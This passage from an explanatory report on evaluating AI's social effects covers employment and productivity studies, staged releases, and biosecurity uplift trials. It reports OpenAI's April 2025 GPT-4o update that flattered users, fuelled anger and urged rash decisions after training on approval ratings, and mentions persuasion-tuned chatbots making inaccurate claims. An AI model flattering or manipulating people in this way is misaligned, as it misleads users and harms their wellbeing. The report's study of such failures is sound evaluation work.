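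Staggered adoption, in which places receive the technology at different times, offers a second check. If participation in the south also drops when its schools get the chatbot, a coincidence becomes less likely. But the north is now a poor comparison because it already has the chatbot. Suppose the ordinary decline is 2 points a year, the chatbot's first-year effect is again −4 points, and its effect in the north grows from −4 to −6 in the second year. The south then falls by 6 points and the north by 4, so the method gives an effect of −2, half the true figure. Researchers need to compare the south with schools that still have no chatbot.

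Surveying more pupils can't remove all the uncertainty, because unrelated local events also change each region's rate. If those changes have a standard deviation of 2 points a year, the changes in two regions without any chatbot will differ by at least 4 points about 16% of the time. With 20 regions in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 1.2 points either side of the estimate.

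Chatbots became available to most workers at about the same time, so studies of employment can rarely use a region without them for comparison. Researchers instead compare occupations with high and low exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Exposure is a prediction about tasks, so workers in an exposed occupation may use little AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

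The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and took November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, as the starting point.

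Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign of extra departures, and base pay changed little.

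The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in more exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share of young people AI put out of work. If two groups of occupations each have 1,000 young workers, and 100 move from the first to the second, the first group will be 18% behind although everyone still has a job. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

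In the two most exposed groups, employment at ages 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, so a slump that hit these occupations at every age can't explain the result, though something that affects only beginners still could. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

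| Adjusted for | Gap (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, from roughly 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could have hurt educated young people. Or the adjustment could be removing part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The data can't distinguish these possibilities, so the two estimates are better read as a range.

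Earlier trends also make the effect harder to estimate. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom. But the occupations were back near their old relative position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years afterward, which a return to normal alone wouldn't explain.

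The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than typical US firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the interval around the survey estimate includes zero. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

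### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer experienced recruits. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

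Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler estimated how much each predicted the change in the junior share of new hires, first separately and then together. In their analysis by state and occupation, one standard deviation more exposure predicted these changes, in percentage points:

| Exposure | Analysed alone | Analysed together |
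|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

A rough calculation shows how an effect of remote work could be wrongly attributed to AI. If only remote work mattered, an analysis that left it out would still produce an "AI effect" of about 0.77 × −1.69 = −1.30 points, very close to the −1.34 in the table. If only AI mattered, an analysis of remote work alone should have produced an effect of about −1.03 points, well short of the actual −1.69.

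The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the remote-work measure comes from real job advertisements in 2021 and 2022, whereas the AI measure is a prediction of what the technology could do. If the AI measure is inaccurate, some of AI's effect would be attributed to remote work. In simulations, Lambert and Schindler found that random errors in the AI measure would rarely produce the pattern they observed, but the errors may not be random. The measure could overstate AI use across a whole class of occupations, such as those where confidentiality rules prevent workers from using chatbots.

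They also looked at employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022. These firms later shifted away from junior staff by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms with similar exposure. This is better evidence than exposure alone, although firms choose whether to allow remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, in which case some of AI's effect could be wrongly attributed to remote work.

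Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. The two studies used different data and defined "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age, while Lambert and Schindler used the position and the worker's history. A study of pay by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), supports the remote-work explanation. Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-work occupations and no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones.

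The timing doesn't establish the cause either. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT, while Lambert and Schindler describe a break in late 2022. If the decline began before ChatGPT, something else started it, but AI could still have prolonged it. The European Central Bank, as quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), considers the evidence insufficient to attribute the pattern to either cause. That seems right for now. Young workers in exposed office jobs have fallen behind, and AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody has determined how much of the decline is due to it.

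### Unemployment among recent graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a different indicator, the unemployment rate, from a monthly US household survey. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't in the official unemployment figures added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

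Comparing young graduates with older graduates, who have similar qualifications, allows for a general fall in demand for people with degrees. Comparing them with young people without degrees, who are also near the start of their careers, allows for a general freeze on hiring beginners. But AI may affect either comparison group. If young graduates who can't find office work take jobs in shops, unemployment may rise among people without degrees, and the difference between the groups will shrink. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that because unemployment has risen in both groups, AI is probably not to blame, but this kind of displacement could produce the same pattern.

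A modest effect would also be hard to see in these figures. Summer unemployment among graduates has averaged between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, so a rise of half a point would be well within the usual variation. The finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who becomes a waiter instead of an analyst still counts as employed.

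### More code, but not more use

AI's effect on individuals can be larger than its effect on society, as in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI greatly increased coding activity, but that software releases rose less and downloads did not rise to match. An evaluator who measured only coding activity would have greatly overestimated what the public received.

One possible reason is that writing code is no longer the slowest step, so extra code waits for someone to review, test or package it. Another is that developers are writing programs that few people need. Downloads can also understate the benefit, because they don't measure whether a program got better, and software written for use inside one company may never appear in public download counts. An evaluator could add measures of what users want from software, such as how quickly developers fix reported faults.

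*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) studied open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no sustained rise in activity. In the main set of projects, activity had been growing before adoption and did not reliably jump afterwards. Comparing each project with its own past can't separate the effect of AI from the normal course of a project. For example, developers may adopt new tools during a busy period that would have ended anyway.

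The share of changes that fixed bugs rose after adoption. *From Conversation to Contribution* attributes most of the rise to a fall in the total number of changes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the code worse. If a project goes from 20 fixes among 100 changes to 20 among 80, the share rises from 20% to 25% with no extra bugs.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

Developers have a serious objection that this work rarely helps them decide whether to release a particular model, because social effects can rarely be traced to one model or measured in time. The employment data, for example, cover more than three years in which many companies released many models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also couldn't link the payrolls to each firm's use of AI, because ADP's records don't identify the firms.

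Better data would not fully solve the problem. Suppose three companies sell chatbots that can each do a junior analyst's routine work. If one company withdraws its product, employers will switch to the other two and won't rehire anyone. Judged by what changes when it is withdrawn, each model has no effect, although the three together have eliminated the jobs. Estimates of such effects are therefore more useful for decisions about a whole class of products, such as how much a government should spend on retraining, than for deciding whether to release one model.

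Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of one product. When a single chatbot dominates the market and some places can't use it, they can compare those places with the rest, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did in their study of Stack Overflow. The same approach could work for a feature that only one company offers.

The delay is easier to reduce than the problem of attribution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap for young workers in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, but they now publish monthly indicators. Hiring gives an earlier warning than total employment. Suppose firms normally replace 3% of their junior staff each month, and AI leads them to immediately cut hiring by 20%. Total junior employment falls by only 0.6% in the first month and about 6% in the first year. If nothing else changes, it will eventually fall by 20%.

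Tests at the other layers can also give early warning. Weidinger and colleagues note that if a system performs worse for some groups of users, those groups may later suffer more of its social effects. Researchers can use such a result to decide which indicator to watch, but not to estimate how large the effect will be.

Developers could also publish forecasts before a release. Jacobs reports in *AI has not yet disrupted US employment* that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted US unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. People can check this forecast because it has a number and a date, but not until 2030. If a developer instead forecast junior hiring six and twelve months after release, with a range for each, people could find out much sooner whether its expectations were wrong. The forecast should also include what the developer expects to happen without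 the new model, because otherwise a fall in hiring caused by a recession could make the prediction look correct.

Besides providing more time, a staged release can provide a comparison if the company gives the new model to randomly chosen users first and compares them with users who are still waiting. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, two groups of 157,000, enough to detect a shift of half a percentage point, make up only 0.04% of the total. This would measure the new model's effect on each user, compared with whatever the others were using.

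Detecting shared losses would require releasing the model to whole towns at a time, which takes a much larger sample. If each town has 10,000 users and the correlation between their results is 0.01, the required sample grows about a hundredfold, to nearly 1,600 towns per group. People in the other towns may also use a rival's model, which would hide part of the effect. A staged release lasting a few weeks could reveal a quick change in what people believe or share, but probably not career changes or social damage that builds up gradually towards a catastrophe.

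Staging is most useful if the developer decides in advance which results would stop the expansion and can still withdraw the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies after publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

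## Deciding what to conclude when the levels disagree

A developer that tests a model at more than one level will sometimes get results that point in opposite directions. Averaging them makes little sense, because a benchmark score and a change in users' knowledge have no common unit. Automatically trusting the study with human participants would be a mistake too, since it may be small, out of date or about a different question. An evaluator can usually find the reason for the conflict in four steps:

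1. Check that both results concern the same model, task and outcome. A developer may have run the benchmark on one version and the trial on an earlier one. "Safe" may mean safe for an average person in one test and safe for someone in severe difficulty in another, as in *Safe for Whom?*.
2. Check that each test could have found the effect. A small trial can miss a large effect, and a trial of beginners is weak evidence about practised users. On the model's side, poor prompting can hide an ability.
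3. Look for the step at which people changed the result. In the Oxford medical trial, transcripts showed that users left out symptoms and then struggled to pick the right suggestion.
4. Decide which result answers the question at hand. A team deciding whether to filter a subject needs to know what the model can produce, while a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs to know what pupils learn from it.

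Many conflicts disappear at the first step because the two tests measured different things. The table sorts some cases by whether each kind of evidence was reassuring or alarming.

| | User evidence reassuring | User evidence alarming |
|---|---|---|
| **Model test reassuring** | GPT-4o update of April 2025, before release: good test results, and trial users liked it | The same update after release: it flattered users and encouraged rash decisions. Oxford medical trial: models did well alone, users did not |
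| **Model test alarming** | Chatbots for political research: models make factual errors, but users learned about as much as with a search engine | Chatbots told to persuade: many inaccurate claims, and large shifts in opinion |

The GPT-4o update appears twice because the evidence about it changed within days. It first appears in the cell where everything looks fine, which shows that agreement between levels doesn't prove that everything is fine.

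### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad effect could have reached many people.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had checked the update. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and other signals suggested that they liked it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model at length before release thought the new version's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were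 more concerned about tone and style.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases covered sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh experts' vague unease against good scores and satisfied users, and it launched the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

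The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. A larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. The test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the update, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

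OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, in which every part works. But the update is a poor argument for preferring user evidence to model tests, because there were gaps in what OpenAI measured at both levels, and users' response persuaded it to launch. A benchmark of flattery and deference, such as the one Huang and colleagues later built, might have caught the problem without any participants.

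After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users try models early and give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the rollback, so they don't show whether the new process works. OpenAI also reported no measurements of how the sycophantic version affected the people who used it, so the amount of harm is unknown.

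### Factual errors without a measured loss of knowledge

Chatbots get facts wrong, which is a worry when voters consult them. In their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated about a fifth of the models' claims about British political issues inaccurate. Those models were trying to persuade people, so the error rate for ordinary questions may differ. Still, an evaluator with only this result might expect people who research politics with a chatbot to end up misinformed.

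Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents, recruited on Prolific, to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again.

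Researching a topic made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, whether they used a chatbot or search. The benefit was 0.26 in the units of the study's statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

This doesn't quite prove that the two tools are equally good. Before looking at the results, Luettgau and colleagues had defined any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. An equivalence test requires the interval to lie entirely within this range, but they count theirs in favour of equivalence even though it contains the whole range. The results are compatible with chatbots giving a third less benefit than search, or 50% more. The researchers did no formal power analysis, and even if the estimated difference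 had been exactly zero, they would have needed about 5,500 participants to narrow the interval enough.

Other evidence makes a large difference less likely. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two preregistered experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, with nationally representative US samples. People using ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and mostly did no better or worse than people using Google. Similar averages could still hide differences between groups, a possibility that Jaidka and Furniturewala raise for men's and women's political knowledge in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*.

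The error rate and the trial can both be right. Websites contain errors too, so the trial compared two imperfect sources. A chatbot can also correct more misconceptions than it creates. And the questionnaire had only 16 statements, so a chatbot's false claim about anything else wouldn't have changed the score. The trial is the better guide to whether voters lose knowledge by switching from search engines to chatbots, but the error rate matters more to someone who wants to know when the polling station closes.

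A second part of the study seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. Luettgau and colleagues gave 1,711 people either ordinary GPT-4o or a version told to persuade them or to support their existing views, and found no difference in what the groups came to believe. But the group given ordinary GPT-4o also discussed the political issues with it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' control group chatted about something neutral. Luettgau and colleagues also mainly measured belief in factual statements rather than support for a policy. A persuasive chatbot could shift opinions on immigration policy without changing what people believe about the number of immigrants.

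The trial's reassuring result also applies only to the products it covered. The chatbots couldn't search the web, as most now can, and Luettgau and colleagues left out models known for strong political bias. UK AISI's plain-language summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but accepts that newer models could behave differently. That conclusion is fair for short research sessions with mainstream chatbots in 2024 or 2025, but not much beyond them.

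### Capable models and slower programmers

The levels can also disagree about performance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had found by 2025 that AI could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours. It then tested whether AI saved programmers time on real work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so they could compare each developer's work with and without it. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

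Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings and interviews help show where the developers lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up what it produced. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of those projects. They warn that the study was too small to test each cause reliably.

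METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it was, because it lacked adequate tests or didn't meet the project's standards for formatting and quality. Many coding benchmarks give full marks to code that passes automatic tests. In the trial, the developer still had to turn the code into something the project would accept. The benchmarks and the trial therefore measured different outcomes, and neither result refutes the other.

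An evaluator can use such a discrepancy to improve the test that is easier to run. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of generated code that works but that users often misunderstand. Evaluators can then add a test of whether the code is easy to read. A coding benchmark could also deduct marks for missing documentation.

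Becker and colleagues found the slowdown among experts working in code they knew well, using the tools of early 2025. They point out that someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might save a lot of time. METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools were useless.

### A follow-up that AI users avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they suggest that AI had become more helpful. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the true effect.

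The main problem was that developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

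This selection can hide a benefit. If AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, the true saving is 20%. If developers withhold 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of 12.5% on the remaining 80 tasks, and if they withhold all 40, it will show no saving.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and it is considering other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and a given effect would be harder to detect.

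Asking developers how much AI helps them avoids these problems, but the first trial showed that their beliefs can differ from what is measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate refers to a month when METR's own trial was recording a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different groups, and value isn't the same as speed, so the estimates could still be right. But METR has tentative reasons to doubt their size, and its own staff, who knew about the gap found in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

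### How long a human study stays valid

The tools tested in METR's first trial were out of date in less than a year. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than its early-2025 estimates had suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models advance from week to week, while a large study of people can take months to plan, run and analyse. Four of the six companies whose models Huang and colleagues tested released a new one in September 2026 alone.

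Findings from the same study can go out of date at different rates because they depend on different things. The 19% slowdown depended on particular models, so it aged quickly. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is about people and may hold for longer, although METR's later data can't confirm it. A study's comparison group can also go out of date. As search engines add AI-written answers, fewer people search without AI, as the comparison group did in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

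A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually goes out of date sooner than a finding that it has one. If a model helped beginners carry out a harmful task last year, a more capable successor probably will too, unless the developer has added safeguards. But a model's failure to help is weak evidence about its successor. This asymmetry doesn't apply to behaviour such as flattery, which developers can increase or reduce through training, as the large improvement in xAI's Grok models shows.

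Researchers can make old results safer to use by stating what would make them obsolete when they publish them. They might say that a finding of no uplift expires when a new model scores 10 points higher on the most relevant benchmark, when the product gains the ability to run programs, or when typical users have had another year of practice. Researchers would have to use judgement to set the exact limits, but stating them would make it harder for a developer to keep citing a reassuring trial of an outdated version of its product.

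### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to get more use out of each trial. Researchers would collect past measurements of the uplift ratio *U* (performance with AI divided by performance without it) and fit an equation of the form

*U* ≈ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

where each *B* is the model's score on a benchmark and each *β* is the amount by which uplift tends to change when that score rises by one point. For a minor new version, the developer would run the benchmarks, calculate the expected uplift, and save human trials for spot checks and for forecasts above a set limit.

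The benchmarks would differ by subject. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest graduate-level biology exams and instruction-following tests for biological risk, and coding and exploit-writing tests for cybersecurity. Choosing them carefully matters because general ability doesn't predict everything. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra outperform Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found that both behaved more often than Grok in ways that could encourage unhealthy attachment.

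Nobody has shown that the method works for harmful uplift, and there is little data to test it with. The public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list contain only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks. The ratio can also differ between studies of the same model. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons was 2.1, but a later Anthropic study of the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model. Chance or differences in the participants or scoring may explain the gap, but the model's benchmark scores can't, because they are the same in both cases.

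A more basic weakness is that the equation has no term for users or products. Suppose that, in past trials of an ordinary chatbot, uplift followed the rule *U* = 0.5 + 0.015 × score on a single benchmark. A new version scores 84, so the forecast is 1.76, below a limit of 2. The developer then lets the chatbot open files and run programs, and users' actual uplift rises to 2.3. The benchmark tests the model without these tools, so the score stays at 84 and the forecast stays at 1.76. The same error would occur if users learned to ask better questions.

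Vaccaro and colleagues say that uplift depends heavily on context. They want trials to vary users' familiarity with the model, the tools around it, the computing power it uses to answer, any specialised training, and the chance to practise over repeated sessions. Researchers could add these factors to the equation, but even with two settings each, five factors make 32 combinations, and researchers would need human data from enough of them to see how the factors interact. For now, the forecast is most believable for a small update to a model whose users and product have stayed the same.

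If developers run a new trial only when the forecast is high, they will discover forecasts that were too high but never those that were too low, which are the dangerous kind. They should therefore also run trials on some randomly chosen versions with low forecasts, and on any version that comes with a major change to the product, whatever its benchmark scores.

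## Testing whether AI helps people cause mass harm

Evaluators of biological and chemical misuse test whether a chatbot could bring a person closer to making a weapon than ordinary tools would. They measure this difference, called uplift, with a randomised user study in which participants attempt a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The control group can use the internet, because an attacker without AI could use it too. Few participants finish a hard task, so researchers usually record which steps each person completed as well as the final result.

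Researchers recruit novices if they worry that AI could let more people attempt an attack, and experts if they worry that it could help trained people carry out a worse one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with university-level training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Even if novices get little help from a model in a trial, it could therefore still help trained users. The trials described below all concern biology, so they are weaker evidence about chemical weapons.

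### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

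Together, the five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The three core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

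The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, and only four members of that group later reported occasional use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

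The table compares the share of participants who completed the core sequence with two sets of expectations.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the AI group did slightly worse than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

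AI users succeeded more often than the control group in four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment.

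Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that AI users had a higher completion rate than control participants on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at successive steps, and a few who start well can keep their group ahead throughout. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

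Whether that extra progress matters depends on why people stopped. If they ran out of time, more AI users might have finished with another month. If nearly everyone failed at the last step, reaching it sooner would not help an attacker.

The participants' chat logs suggest that the models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. AI users requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

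### What the trial rules out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so there is very little to compare. With 76 people per group and 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true success rate among AI users was at least about 22%, by the sample-size formula for two success rates. Hong and colleagues tested only for an increase, which lowers that threshold to about 20%, still three times the control group's rate. Because five people in the control group succeeded, at least 13 AI users would have had to finish for the result to be significant. A new trial with the same control rate would need about 320 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate.

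The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from about 10 fewer successes per 100 novices to about 7 more. These results are strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete these tasks within eight weeks, but they are not evidence that the models made no difference.

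Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single analysis. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped. They conclude that AI is unlikely to multiply the success rate by more than 2.6 on average. This conclusion is reasonable for similar novices and tasks, but the analysis was not planned in advance, and its estimates for tasks that hardly anyone completed rely partly on results from tasks that many people completed.

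A modest effect on each task could still matter, because a real project has many steps. If AI made each of ten independent steps 1.1 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 2.6 times as likely to. The trial showed no sign of such a build-up over three tasks, since the same analysis estimated the effect on the core sequence at 1.32. But the interval around that estimate is also wide (0.69 to 2.35).

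How reassuring these results are depends on how large an effect a developer considers dangerous. In a worked example for developers, McCaslin and colleagues list an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one possible sign of elevated concern. The Cambridge trial easily rules out an effect that large, but a developer whose limit was a doubling of the success rate could not cite it as proof of safety.

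### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much bigger effect when novices worked on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet search. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

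Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two groups. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so AI clearly improved accuracy. But only ten participants answered the written questions, so it is less clear how well the result would hold for other people.

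On two of the tests, both about viruses and other pathogens, novices with AI also outscored experts who worked without it.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

These scores show that a novice can submit an expert-level answer without an expert's skills. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores don't show the best an expert could do.

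That possibility helps explain why the computer-based and physical results differ. On most of the computer-based tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who used it, so a novice could gain a great deal by copying its answers. Copying answers isn't enough to keep cells alive, because the person has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. This may be why participants in the laboratory preferred videos.

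Laboratory work also gives feedback. Participants whose cells died knew they had made a mistake, and they had weeks to look for the cause and try again. Someone answering a written question without AI may never learn that the answer is wrong. Time and feedback therefore let the laboratory control group catch up in a way that a written test does not.

Much of AI's benefit may lie in finding the right information, which a patient person can also do with a search engine. One computer-based task supports this explanation. The researchers gave all participants the main scientific paper on the subject, and those without AI scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for those with it. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help.

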